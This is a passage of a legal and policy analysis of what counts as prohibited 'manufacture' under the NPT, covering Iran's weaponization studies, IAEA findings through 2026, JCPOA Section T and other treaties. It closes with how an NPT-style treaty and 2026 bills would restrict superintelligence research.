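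Trial parts are a harder case. The agency had information that Iran did preparatory work, without nuclear material, towards making uranium components for a nuclear explosive device. Suppose someone doing this work had shaped a practice part from a substitute metal. It might "only have relevance" to a bomb in Foster's sense, because nobody would make it except to learn how to make the real part. One could also argue that it is not a component, because it could never go into a working bomb. The first argument seems better, because a rule that exempted practice parts would let a state perfect every component before making a real one. The agency did not report that Iran had produced such parts. In September 2015, Iran told the agency that it had done no metallurgical work specifically designed for nuclear devices, and refused to discuss similar work with other applications.

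Most of the remaining activities were studies. The agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented. A computer model is neither a prototype nor a component, so on the narrow and middle readings modelling is not manufacture, even when it clearly concerns a bomb. On the wide reading, the modelling before 2004 probably counts as manufacture if it belonged to a programme to acquire weapons. It is doubtful that the later modelling counts even on that reading, since the agency found no coordinated effort behind it, and a few scientists may run calculations without any decision by their government.

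In 1968, Britain and the United States assured Australia that the treaty allowed research short of manufacture, even if it aimed at a weapons capability. Those assurances would help Iran argue that its studies were legal. They were given to an ally and are not binding, but either government would find it awkward to argue now that they applied only to allies. Iran has had little use for the argument because it denies that the studies took place, and defending them as legal would undercut that denial.

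### Foreign help

Iran acknowledged contacts with intermediaries of a clandestine nuclear supply network in 1987 and the early 1990s. It received a handwritten one-page offer of help with enrichment technology and a 15-page document that described, among other things, how to make components from enriched uranium metal. Iran said it had not asked for the 15-page document. Pakistan later confirmed it had an identical copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency also had information that Iran might have received design information for a nuclear explosive device in the early 1990s.

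The enrichment technology counts as "assistance in the manufacture" of a weapon only on the wide reading, which treats enriching uranium for a bomb as part of manufacture. The 15-page document is more damaging because it dealt with making metal parts, a step much closer to a weapon. Iran claimed that it had not asked for the document, but this would not be a complete defence, because Article II forbids a state to *receive* assistance as well as to seek it.

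But receiving a document is not quite the same as receiving assistance, since a buyer is not obviously helped by an unwanted paper that a supplier slips into a package. The agency found no indications of Iranian activities that it could trace directly to the document, or to any design information from the network. However, Iran apparently kept the document, and the agency identified it only during discussions in 2005. The case against Libya was stronger, because Libya did not claim that its programme had been peaceful. The rule on assistance is the most direct way to show a violation by Iran without relying on the wide reading, but it depends on information that the agency qualified with "may".

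### The American finding of 2005

The United States accused Iran of violating Article II before the public had seen much of this evidence. The State Department told Congress in 1993 that Iran was in the early stages of developing a weapons programme. In 2003 it reported that aspects of Iran's activity violated its NPT commitments, without naming an article. In August 2005 it concluded that Iran was "pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons" and had sought and received assistance for it, in violation of Article II.

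The published evidence was mostly about the fuel cycle. Iran had hidden its enrichment programme, admitted parts of it only when inspectors presented evidence, and demolished a building that an opposition group had linked to weapons work. The department also thought that the programme made no economic sense. Russia was offering to supply fuel for the Bushehr power reactor throughout its life, and Iran did not have enough uranium of its own to fuel even one reactor for that long. The department estimated that Iran wasted more energy by burning off natural gas than all its planned reactors could produce.

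These facts are good grounds for suspicion, but the finding also depended on a change of wording. In the introduction to its report, the department described an Article II violation as "an effort to manufacture or otherwise acquire" a nuclear weapon, whereas Article II forbids states to manufacture one. An effort to manufacture something can begin years before the manufacturing does, so the added words settled the disputed question in the department's favour. Its conclusion is reasonable on the wide reading but does not follow on the middle one, because the department named no prototype and no single-use component. It cited Iran's experiments with uranium metal, but noted in the same sentence that the metal had uses in Iran's laser enrichment programme.

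The department also assessed in 2005 that Iran's weapons programme was "ongoing". Two years later the American intelligence agencies dated its end to 2003. They defined a nuclear weapons programme as weapon design, weaponization and covert enrichment or conversion, and expressly excluded Iran's declared civil work. The two assessments agree about the years before 2003, but both can be right about 2005 only if declared enrichment was itself part of an effort to manufacture a bomb. The disagreement over "manufacture" therefore exists within the US government as well as between the United States and others.

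### Joyner, Ford and Persbo

In 2012 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked three specialists whether the IAEA was applying the correct legal standards to Iran. Christopher Ford had been a senior non-proliferation official in the State Department, Daniel Joyner is a law professor, and Andreas Persbo had already disagreed with the American reliance on intent. In the first two rounds of their exchange, reprinted in *IAEA Legal Standards* (Ford 2012), they argued about what the agency may investigate, not about what "manufacture" means.

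Joyner took the most restrictive view, arguing that Iran's safeguards agreement lets the agency verify only that *declared* nuclear material has not gone to weapons. The agency had reported verifying this every time, so in his view Iran was in full compliance. He accepted that Iran had breached its agreement in the past but thought it had since put that right. He concluded that the agency had no authority to investigate weaponization or to publish its November 2011 annex. He added that the Additional Protocol would have been pointless if inspectors could look for undeclared material without it.

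Ford replied that the agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, not just what Iran chooses to declare. He pointed out that on Joyner's reading, Iran would never have breached its safeguards agreement, even while it was secretly enriching uranium. He also relied on the Security Council's order that Iran give the agency more access than its agreement required. Joyner answered that one international organisation cannot enlarge the powers of another.

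Persbo agreed with Ford that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. He cited Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who had likened the agency to a tax inspector. A tax inspector who could look only at the income people chose to report would not be much use. To explain the agency's interest in weaponization, Persbo wrote that such activities are themselves indicators that a state may be misusing nuclear material, a link the other two had not spelled out.

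Ford and Persbo have the stronger argument on undeclared material. The word "all" strongly supports their reading, which the Board of Governors had reaffirmed in 1995. Joyner's point about the Additional Protocol is weaker than it looks, because a state that already has a duty can still agree to give inspectors better means of checking compliance. His objection is stronger against investigating weapon design for its own sake. Persbo's link answers that objection only while the design work might lead inspectors to hidden material. By 2015 the agency had found that any material available to the AMAD Plan would have fallen within the normal uncertainties of nuclear accounting, so the connection between the studies and the agency's legal task was rather weak.

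Joyner, Persbo and Ford disagreed much less about the treaty itself than their tone suggested. Joyner insisted that a state that fails to comply with its safeguards agreement does not automatically breach the treaty. Persbo also thought that a state could comply with one and not the other, and wrote that Iran's compliance with the NPT "has not been established", without accusing Iran of a violation. Even Ford based his case on safeguards and Security Council resolutions rather than on Article II.

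### Why the Board cited safeguards and not Article II

The IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and again on 12 June 2025, both times citing its safeguards agreement. In the 2025 resolution, the Board stressed the agency's role in verifying Iran's "NPT Safeguards obligations". According to the German broadcaster DW, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites constituted non-compliance with the agreement. Nineteen of the 35 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote.

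The Board's authority extends only to the safeguards agreement, and a safeguards case is far easier to prove. If inspectors find uranium particles at a place Iran never declared, Iran has to explain them. The Board does not have to know whether the people who worked there wanted a bomb, or whether their work had reached the stage of manufacture. The agency assessed that the sites in the 2025 case had belonged to the same kind of structured programme it had described in 2011, but the finding concerned missing explanations, not the weaponization studies.

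In December 2015 the Board received the agency's most complete account of those studies and closed its consideration of the matter without making any finding about Article II. The agreement to limit Iran's future programme was about to take effect, and few governments wanted to reopen an argument about work that had mostly ended twelve years earlier. That was probably sensible diplomacy, but it meant that the international body with the best evidence did not address the legal question.

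### How Israel and the United States justified the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's vote. Netanyahu said that Iran had taken unprecedented steps in recent months to turn its enriched uranium into weapons, and Israel described the operation as a pre-emptive act against an imminent threat. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. It invoked collective self-defence in a letter to the Security Council, and said it aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop the threat that Iran would acquire and use a nuclear weapon.

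These arguments concern self-defence and do not depend on Article II. A state may violate the treaty by manufacturing a bomb without being about to attack anyone, and the treaty does not authorise other parties to use force against a violator. An imminent threat might also come from a state that is not bound by the treaty. Israel has never joined the NPT, so it could not claim that Iran had broken a promise to it under the treaty.

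Netanyahu's claim about recent steps, if true, would still matter for Article II because it concerned new weaponization rather than the old studies. The public evidence for it was thin. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said during the war that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to move towards a weapon. At the time, neither Israel nor the United States published a case as detailed as the agency's 2011 annex. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the strikes illegal.

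### Sanctions, a second war and a new report to the Security Council

The strikes severely damaged the plants and also disrupted inspections, as Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the procedure in the 2015 deal for restoring UN sanctions. The old resolutions came back into effect in late September, although Russia, China and Iran reject the move as invalid. The resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment, so for governments that accept that they are back in force, Iranian enrichment is unlawful whatever Article II means. Those governments have even less need to ask when enrichment becomes manufacture.

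In November 2025 the Board passed another resolution, in which it recalled its finding that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2025). Iran responded by cancelling an arrangement with the agency for resuming safeguards at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. On 10 June the IAEA Board demanded full information and access by 21 votes to 3, with ten abstentions. The Associated Press reported that American aircraft had struck Iran early the same day (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access*). The Board's resolution, too, rested on safeguards, and its preamble recalled the finding of June 2025 (IAEA 2026). The Arms Control Association reports that in June 2026 the Board also found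 Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, because Iran had refused access to the bombed sites and had not updated its reports on nuclear material. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association expects no action there, because Russia and China both opposed the report and can veto any resolution.

| Date | Who judged | Outcome |
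|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | US State Department | Breach of Articles II and III and of the safeguards agreement |
| September 2005 | IAEA Board | Breach of the safeguards agreement |
| 2006–2010 | UN Security Council | Orders to suspend enrichment and cooperate, with no finding on Article II |
| December 2015 | IAEA Board | Weaponization inquiry closed, with no finding on Article II |
| June 2025 | IAEA Board | Breach of the safeguards agreement |
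| June 2026 | IAEA Board | Breach of safeguards obligations, according to the Arms Control Association |
| September 2026 | IAEA Board | Breach of the safeguards agreement reported to the Security Council |

The loss of access has weakened the evidence just when suspicion is highest. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential agency report of 13 November. Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025. Grossi had said the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the first war. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether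 it contains nuclear material.

A stockpile of uranium enriched so far beyond the needs of Iran's power reactor tends to show a violation on the wide reading, but on the middle reading it is not evidence of one until somebody makes a component. Foster said in 1968 that stockpiling for a peaceful programme under safeguards was lawful, but Iran can no longer show that its stockpile is under safeguards.

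In late 2026, Iran's case is mostly that it is not responsible for the disruption of safeguards. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats to attack its nuclear facilities, but reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allow. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the bombed buildings, where access may be dangerous, but less so for the stockpile, since Iran could at least report where the uranium is.

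As of late November 2026, Iran remained a party to the NPT, and no international body had found it in breach of Article II. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill that September, and Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that a senior member of parliament was still calling for withdrawal two months later. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026), another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that Iran would stay in the treaty on instructions from higher officials. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon. Building a weapon before withdrawing would violate Article II on every reading of "manufacture", because the treaty would still bind Iran when it finished the bomb.

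## Agreements that list the forbidden preparations

In December 2015 the IAEA's Board closed its inquiry into Iran's weaponization studies without asking whether any of them amounted to "manufacture". The nuclear deal about to take effect made that question less urgent because it listed specific activities that Iran promised to avoid, including some that a scientist could do at a desk. Other treaties use general words that cover earlier stages than "manufacture", such as "develop" or "research". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a general prohibition with lists.

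### The four categories of Section T

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with the five nuclear-weapon states, Germany and the European Union. Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Parsing the Iran Deal*, point out that the NPT has no specific restrictions on activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive device, whereas the JCPOA does. Those restrictions are in Section T of Annex I, a single paragraph in the text that the UN Security Council (2016) publishes with its Resolution 2231. It has four categories:

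- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;
- multi-point explosive detonation systems "suitable for a nuclear explosive device";
- explosive diagnostic systems, meaning certain specialised cameras, suitable for developing such a device; and
- explosively driven neutron sources, and specialised materials for them.

Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use anything in these categories, so it could break the promise long before it built anything. It could work on detonation and diagnostic systems only if the Joint Commission approved the work "for non-nuclear purposes" and the work was subject to monitoring. Iran and the other participants each had a seat on the commission. The bans on simulating bombs and on neutron sources had no exceptions. Civilian demand probably explains the difference. *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc, 2017) notes that oil exploration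 laboratories also use multi-point detonation systems. Hardly any civilian engineer needs to simulate a nuclear bomb.

The Commission could approve exceptions only for non-nuclear purposes, and Western governments and the European Union held five of its eight seats. MEMRI, a research group critical of the deal, reads the exceptions as permission for Iran to pursue a nuclear device, but that reading is strained given these rules.

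The word "suitable" makes Section T's ban on detonation systems much wider than Foster's rule on single-use components, which did not cover Iran's detonators because they had other uses. Section T would have banned a detonation system suitable for a bomb even if it had other uses, unless the Commission had approved it for a peaceful purpose.

Still, Section T does not mention preparing for a test or fitting a payload to a missile, although the IAEA had investigated both. It also omits work with uranium and plutonium metal, but another part of the deal covered that. The Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024) explains that Iran agreed not to produce either metal, or do research on working with it, for 15 years. The Joint Commission could approve one exception, for research-reactor fuel.

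### The 2017 dispute over verification

Section T does not mention the IAEA. Murphy (2017), in *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*, reported for Reuters that Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, wanted the parties to clarify how to verify compliance with it. "Our tools are limited," Amano said. In other sections Iran had promised to make declarations, accept safeguards or ensure access, but he saw no such promise in this one. Russia argued that the agency therefore had no authority over Section T, while Western governments and the agency itself disagreed. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the United Nations, responded that the parties "must have a common understanding of its terms" if the deal was to mean anything (Iran Watch, *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections*, 2017).

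Blanc, who had worked on implementing the deal at the State Department, thought there was no crisis. The Russian argument about authority is weak, because Resolution 2231 and the Board's resolution of December 2015 directed the agency to monitor Iran's commitments under the deal and did not exclude Section T. The agency's report of August 2017 listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying. Section Q of the same annex also lets inspectors seek access to undeclared places over "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", which must include a breach of Section T.

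Amano's complaint about tools is more convincing. Under Section Q, the agency must first explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If it then requests access, the two sides have 14 days to agree, the Joint Commission has seven more to advise, and Iran has three to comply. This can take up to 24 days, plus the time needed for the first exchange.

The Belfer Center describes two earlier cases that show when such a delay matters. Iran had more than six months to clean up a centrifuge workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company in 2003, and inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In 2004 it bulldozed a site at Lavisan-Shian, where outsiders suspected centrifuge and weapons research, and put in a garden and a playground before letting inspectors in. The inspectors found no nuclear traces. Most Section T work involves no nuclear material, so 24 days could be enough to remove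 the evidence.

According to Blanc, the agency's technical managers reportedly wanted Iran to declare any past work and equipment that Section T now barred, and wanted the parties to agree on technical specifications for equipment of concern. He expected Iran's declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and he thought specifications might in effect license work just below the thresholds. He wanted inspectors to judge each case in context instead. His objection to specifications applies to any detailed list, because the detail that helps an honest government comply also shows a dishonest one how close it can come to the limit.

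### How Section T lapsed

Section T has no end date. The sections just before it run for 10, 15 or 20 years, and the Belfer Center reads the bans in Section T as lasting "in perpetuity". NTI's *What Would Make a New Iran Deal Better than the Last One?* says they last 15 years. The Belfer Center's reading fits the text better, since the drafters wrote time limits into the neighbouring sections and would presumably have added one here if they had wanted one.

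In practice the ban lasted about ten years at most. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began reducing its compliance in May 2019. In 2025 the three European governments restored the old UN sanctions through a procedure called "snapback". They started it by notifying the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) records. The sanctions return thirty days after such a notice unless the Council votes to keep them lifted, and any permanent member can veto that vote. The revived resolutions prohibit missile development as well as enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, but they predate Section T and do not contain its list.

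Iran regards snapback as void, but its position leads to much the same result. In a letter of 18 October 2025, Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) declared that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had ended that day, as scheduled. In *Letter dated 30 October 2025 from the Permanent Representatives*, Fu, Iravani and Nebenzia (2025) forwarded a joint statement by China, Iran and Russia that the IAEA's mandate to report on verification under the resolution had also lapsed. Neither letter mentions Section T. A lawyer could argue that Iran's promise still holds without the resolution that endorsed it, although the deal was a set of voluntary measures rather than a treaty, the other side had stopped performing its part, and no working Joint Commission remained to approve exceptions.

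In the memorandum that halted the war with the United States in June 2026, Iran again pledged not to build a nuclear weapon. NTI called this pledge "meaningless" without verifiable restrictions and wanted the next agreement to cover weaponization. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) noted that the memorandum did not block Iran's routes to a weapon and left 60 days for nuclear talks. No deal followed, and on 12 November President Donald Trump said the United States did not need one. He told Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the negotiations, to concentrate on domestic issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). As of early December 2026, the main legal limit on Iranian weaponization is again Article II of the NPT, which leaves "manufacture" undefined.

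### Treaties that forbid research or development

Several treaties forbid earlier steps than the NPT does without listing them.

| Agreement | Earliest step it forbids | How it protects civilian work |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Manufacture | A general right to peaceful nuclear energy |
| Treaty of Bangkok, 1995 | Development | A general right to use nuclear energy |
| Treaty of Pelindaba, 1996 | Research | A general right to peaceful nuclear science |
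| Central Asian treaty, 2006 | Research | A general right to peaceful nuclear energy |
| Section T, 2015 | Designing or developing listed items | Joint Commission approval, for two of the four categories |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Development | A statement in the preamble |

Under Article 3 of the Treaty of Pelindaba, African states promise not to "conduct research on, develop, manufacture, stockpile or otherwise acquire" a nuclear explosive device. The Central Asian treaty repeats these words. Both treaties also forbid seeking or receiving help with research, so a state that accepted a bomb design from abroad could not defend itself by arguing that the design was never used in manufacture. They also forbid a state to design a bomb merely to have the option of building one, which Foster's statement left open.

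This wording creates a new uncertainty about what counts as research *on* a nuclear explosive device. Sweden's plutonium experiments of 1972 would be difficult to defend under it even if their only aim was protection. A scientist who studies how to verify that another country has dismantled its warheads also has to learn how warheads work. Neither treaty expressly exempts such research, so a government would have to argue that it is research on defence or disarmament rather than on the device.

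African and Central Asian governments accepted roughly what the Soviet Union had proposed in 1965 and then dropped. Most of them probably gave up little by doing so, because they had no weapons programme. South Africa had built nuclear weapons but dismantled them before it signed. Libya signed the Treaty of Pelindaba in April 1996 while it was secretly seeking a bomb, so its signature is little evidence that it found the ban acceptable. The two treaties are therefore weak evidence that a state like the Australia of 1968, which wanted to keep its nuclear option without breaking its word, would have accepted the same wording.

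The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 2017, forbids its parties ever to "develop, test, produce, manufacture" or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. It does not define these devices or any of the verbs. The two zone treaties list research and development separately, which suggests that development begins after research, perhaps when engineers start work on a particular design. On that reading, a group like Switzerland's Working Committee for Nuclear Issues might breach a ban on research but probably not a ban on development.

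These three treaties rely on IAEA safeguards, which track nuclear material, and none of them gives anyone the routine task of looking for forbidden research. The Treaty of Pelindaba adds a complaints procedure, in which an African commission can ask the IAEA to inspect a suspected state, but somebody has to notice the research before anyone can complain about it.

### Purpose and lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention

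The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, or to engage in "any military preparations" to use them. The overlap between civilian and military uses is a bigger problem in chemistry than in nuclear energy, because industry makes many poisons in huge quantities for ordinary purposes. The drafters dealt with this mainly in Article II, which defines a chemical weapon.

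Under that article, any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one counts as a chemical weapon unless the state intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention resembles the wide reading of "manufacture" in that purpose matters, so the same substance can be lawful in one country and forbidden in another. But the convention also requires the quantity to fit the purpose, which gives outsiders something besides intent to judge. A government that claims to hold a poison for medical research has to explain why it has far more than research needs. Article II of the NPT does not require a state's enriched uranium to match the needs of its reactors. If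 it did, other governments could judge a stockpile like Iran's without proving what its leaders intended.

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with very few peaceful uses, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that companies make on a large commercial scale. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely check. A chemical on none of the schedules can still be a chemical weapon, because the schedules do not define that term.

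### Lists and general words compared

A list gives governments better notice of what they have promised. Section T clearly barred Iran from simulating a bomb on a computer, whereas Australia had to send its allies seven questions about the NPT in 1968 and was still left with a "grey area". The Australian case is evidence against the argument that a grey area deters because a careful government will stay out of it. The country's Defence Committee planned around the uncertainty and calculated how much closer to a weapon Australia could lawfully come. But even a short list may need interpreting. Amano told Reuters that a clearer definition of the technology in Section T would be an improvement.

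General wording handles substitutes much better than a list does. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of the Novichok group, which was then on none of the convention's schedules. It still counted as a chemical weapon because nobody could claim a permitted purpose for it. Chlorine is also unscheduled, because water companies and factories use it widely. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped it on the town of Douma in 2018. A ban limited to the schedules would have covered neither chemical. The parties later added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1, but the change took effect only in June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack.

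The Iran deal had similar gaps. It banned research on uranium and plutonium metallurgy, but Iran could have practised with another metal and claimed to be outside the ban. A replacement deal could ban more activities. The Washington Institute proposes forbidding warhead experiments and any integration of missile and nuclear work. It would also stop Iran from acquiring items that could support weaponization. For these items, it points to the dual-use guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, and describes the guidelines' definitions as very broad.

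That proposal would do more harm to civilian work. Exporters use the guidelines to decide which sales need a licence, and many of the listed items have ordinary industrial buyers. A list protects industry by leaving everything outside it permitted, but it protects less as drafters add dual-use items to close the gaps. Section T eased the problem by letting the Joint Commission approve civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires no such approval for most industrial chemicals, which companies may make in any quantity that a peaceful purpose justifies. A bare ban on "research" has neither an approval process nor an exemption for peaceful purposes, so scientists have to rely on their government's reading of it.

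A list tells inspectors what to look for, which makes the chemical schedules easier to verify because they name substances that factories store, ship and record. It helps much less with Section T. The Belfer Center has the least confidence in detecting small-scale activities without nuclear material, and the Institute for Science and International Security warns that computer modelling is easy to disguise with a cover story. The institute alleges that Iran probably broke the ban on such models after 2016. Blanc had written in October 2017 that there was no credible charge of any prohibited activity. No international body has ruled on the allegation, and inspectors could hardly settle it without access to the computers and the people who used them.

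General bans are even harder to check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including for chemicals that aren't on the convention's schedules. No government used this right in the convention's first 25 years, so routine inspections mostly covered the chemicals and plants that states had to declare.

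## Which AI research would count as prohibited preparation under an NPT-style ban

A treaty against superintelligence would have to separate forbidden research from ordinary AI research. The two overlap heavily, because most methods that might lead to superintelligence also improve products that companies already sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes a detailed way to distinguish them. It includes a draft treaty with commentary on each article.

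The proposed treaty's preamble is modelled on that of the NPT, but its main promise is much wider. Under Article I, a state may not develop superintelligence or seek to, and it may not engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This is close to the ban on preparation that the Soviet Union proposed in 1965 and later dropped. The stated reason is that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a developer might create a superintelligence by accident. The NPT's negotiators did not have this worry, because nuclear bombs are only built deliberately.

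### What the draft defines and restricts

The draft's Article II defines superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Like the Treaty of Tlatelolco's definition of a nuclear weapon, this definition depends on what the object can do. But no safe test could show that a system meets it, so the draft relies mainly on restricting earlier steps. It prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the total computing used in training, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP.

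Under the draft, a developer who exceeds these limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", even if the developer can show that the model was meant for something harmless. This presumption rests on one measurable fact, whereas American officials in 2005 inferred a state's purpose from several warning signs. The presumption applies only to the training limits, however, so it does not cover a scientist who does forbidden research on a few chips.

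Scher and colleagues give two reasons for restricting research as well as training. First, better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, so research itself brings superintelligence closer. Second, some research makes verification harder. More efficient chips, for example, use less electricity, so a secret data centre that used them would be easier to hide. The NPT has no counterpart to the second reason, since it does not forbid research that would make an enrichment plant harder to find.

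Article VIII lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it needs;
- methods of training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or of evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips; and
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

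Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain lawful as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities. An international body would sort restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work. States could not assist prohibited research in any way, including by funding, teaching or publishing it.

The commentary goes further than the article by calling for a ban on all research that *might* make AI more efficient to train or more capable. It also includes methods of running a trained model, which the article's list does not mention. A student who made training two per cent cheaper would probably comply with the article but violate the ban in the commentary. The authors had reason to want the wider ban, because much of the progress they fear comes from steady small improvements, which would accumulate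 if only dramatic ones were banned.

Article VIII mostly classifies research by its likely effect rather than its purpose. This avoids arguments about motives, but the effect of an experiment is often unknown until someone has done it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation. Under the draft, they might have described their work as research on an application, and it would have become clear only afterwards that this description was wrong.

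### Who would interpret the rules and police them

Unlike the NPT, which has no standing body to interpret it, the draft assigns interpretation to a Research Controls division in which every party has a representative. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundary between permitted and prohibited research, and could change that boundary. In an emergency, the head of the wider technical body could change it immediately for up to thirty days. Keeping the change any longer would require approval from an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto.

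This arrangement would settle doubtful cases much faster than the NPT does. But each state would have to punish researchers who break the rules, and an emergency change could immediately make a lawful experiment illegal. A fair version would need to warn researchers before penalties applied.

Enforcement would start domestically, with a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and takes reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from other countries, and auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the research depends on so few people. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the most advanced work.

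The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, while the Iran deal allowed up to 24 days. But the Executive Council must approve every such inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to watch the other.

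*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including financial rewards for informants, automatic review of a company's code and advance registration of research plans. Scher does not consider which research a treaty should forbid, and he acknowledges that some of the methods are not ready to use. He also guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, but the reasoning is sensible, since most researchers want a legal job and most investors avoid illegal projects.

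The nuclear precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for their research rules mostly concern secrecy and employment. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. These examples show that governments can control what scientists publish and influence what they work on. They only weakly support stopping a field altogether, because the American government continued its own weapons research in secret. The research bans in the Pelindaba and Central Asian treaties are closer precedents, but still weak.

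### Bills and voluntary limits in 2026

American legislators have proposed a ban with much less detail about research. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor. The bill has two alternative definitions of the AI it would ban, according to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. One, which resembles the definition by Scher and colleagues, covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

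The second definition is far wider, and a prosecutor could argue that the best models of late 2026 already meet it. Sen. Bernie Sanders, in a statement from his office, described the target as systems "that humanity cannot fully control". This is yet another test, because a weak system might be uncontrollable and a very capable one might be obedient.

The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has written rules for it. It is unclear from the summary which research that phrase covers. Anyone who tried to evade the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Facing that penalty, a researcher would need to know whether a small experiment counts as advanced development. The agency's rules might settle this, but the pause would start before they existed.

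An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), targets data centres instead. Data centres are much easier to identify than ideas, but a moratorium on building them would leave researchers free to improve AI with the computers they already had.

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments cover how the companies manage their work and do not forbid any kind of research.

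### Foster's tests applied to eight activities

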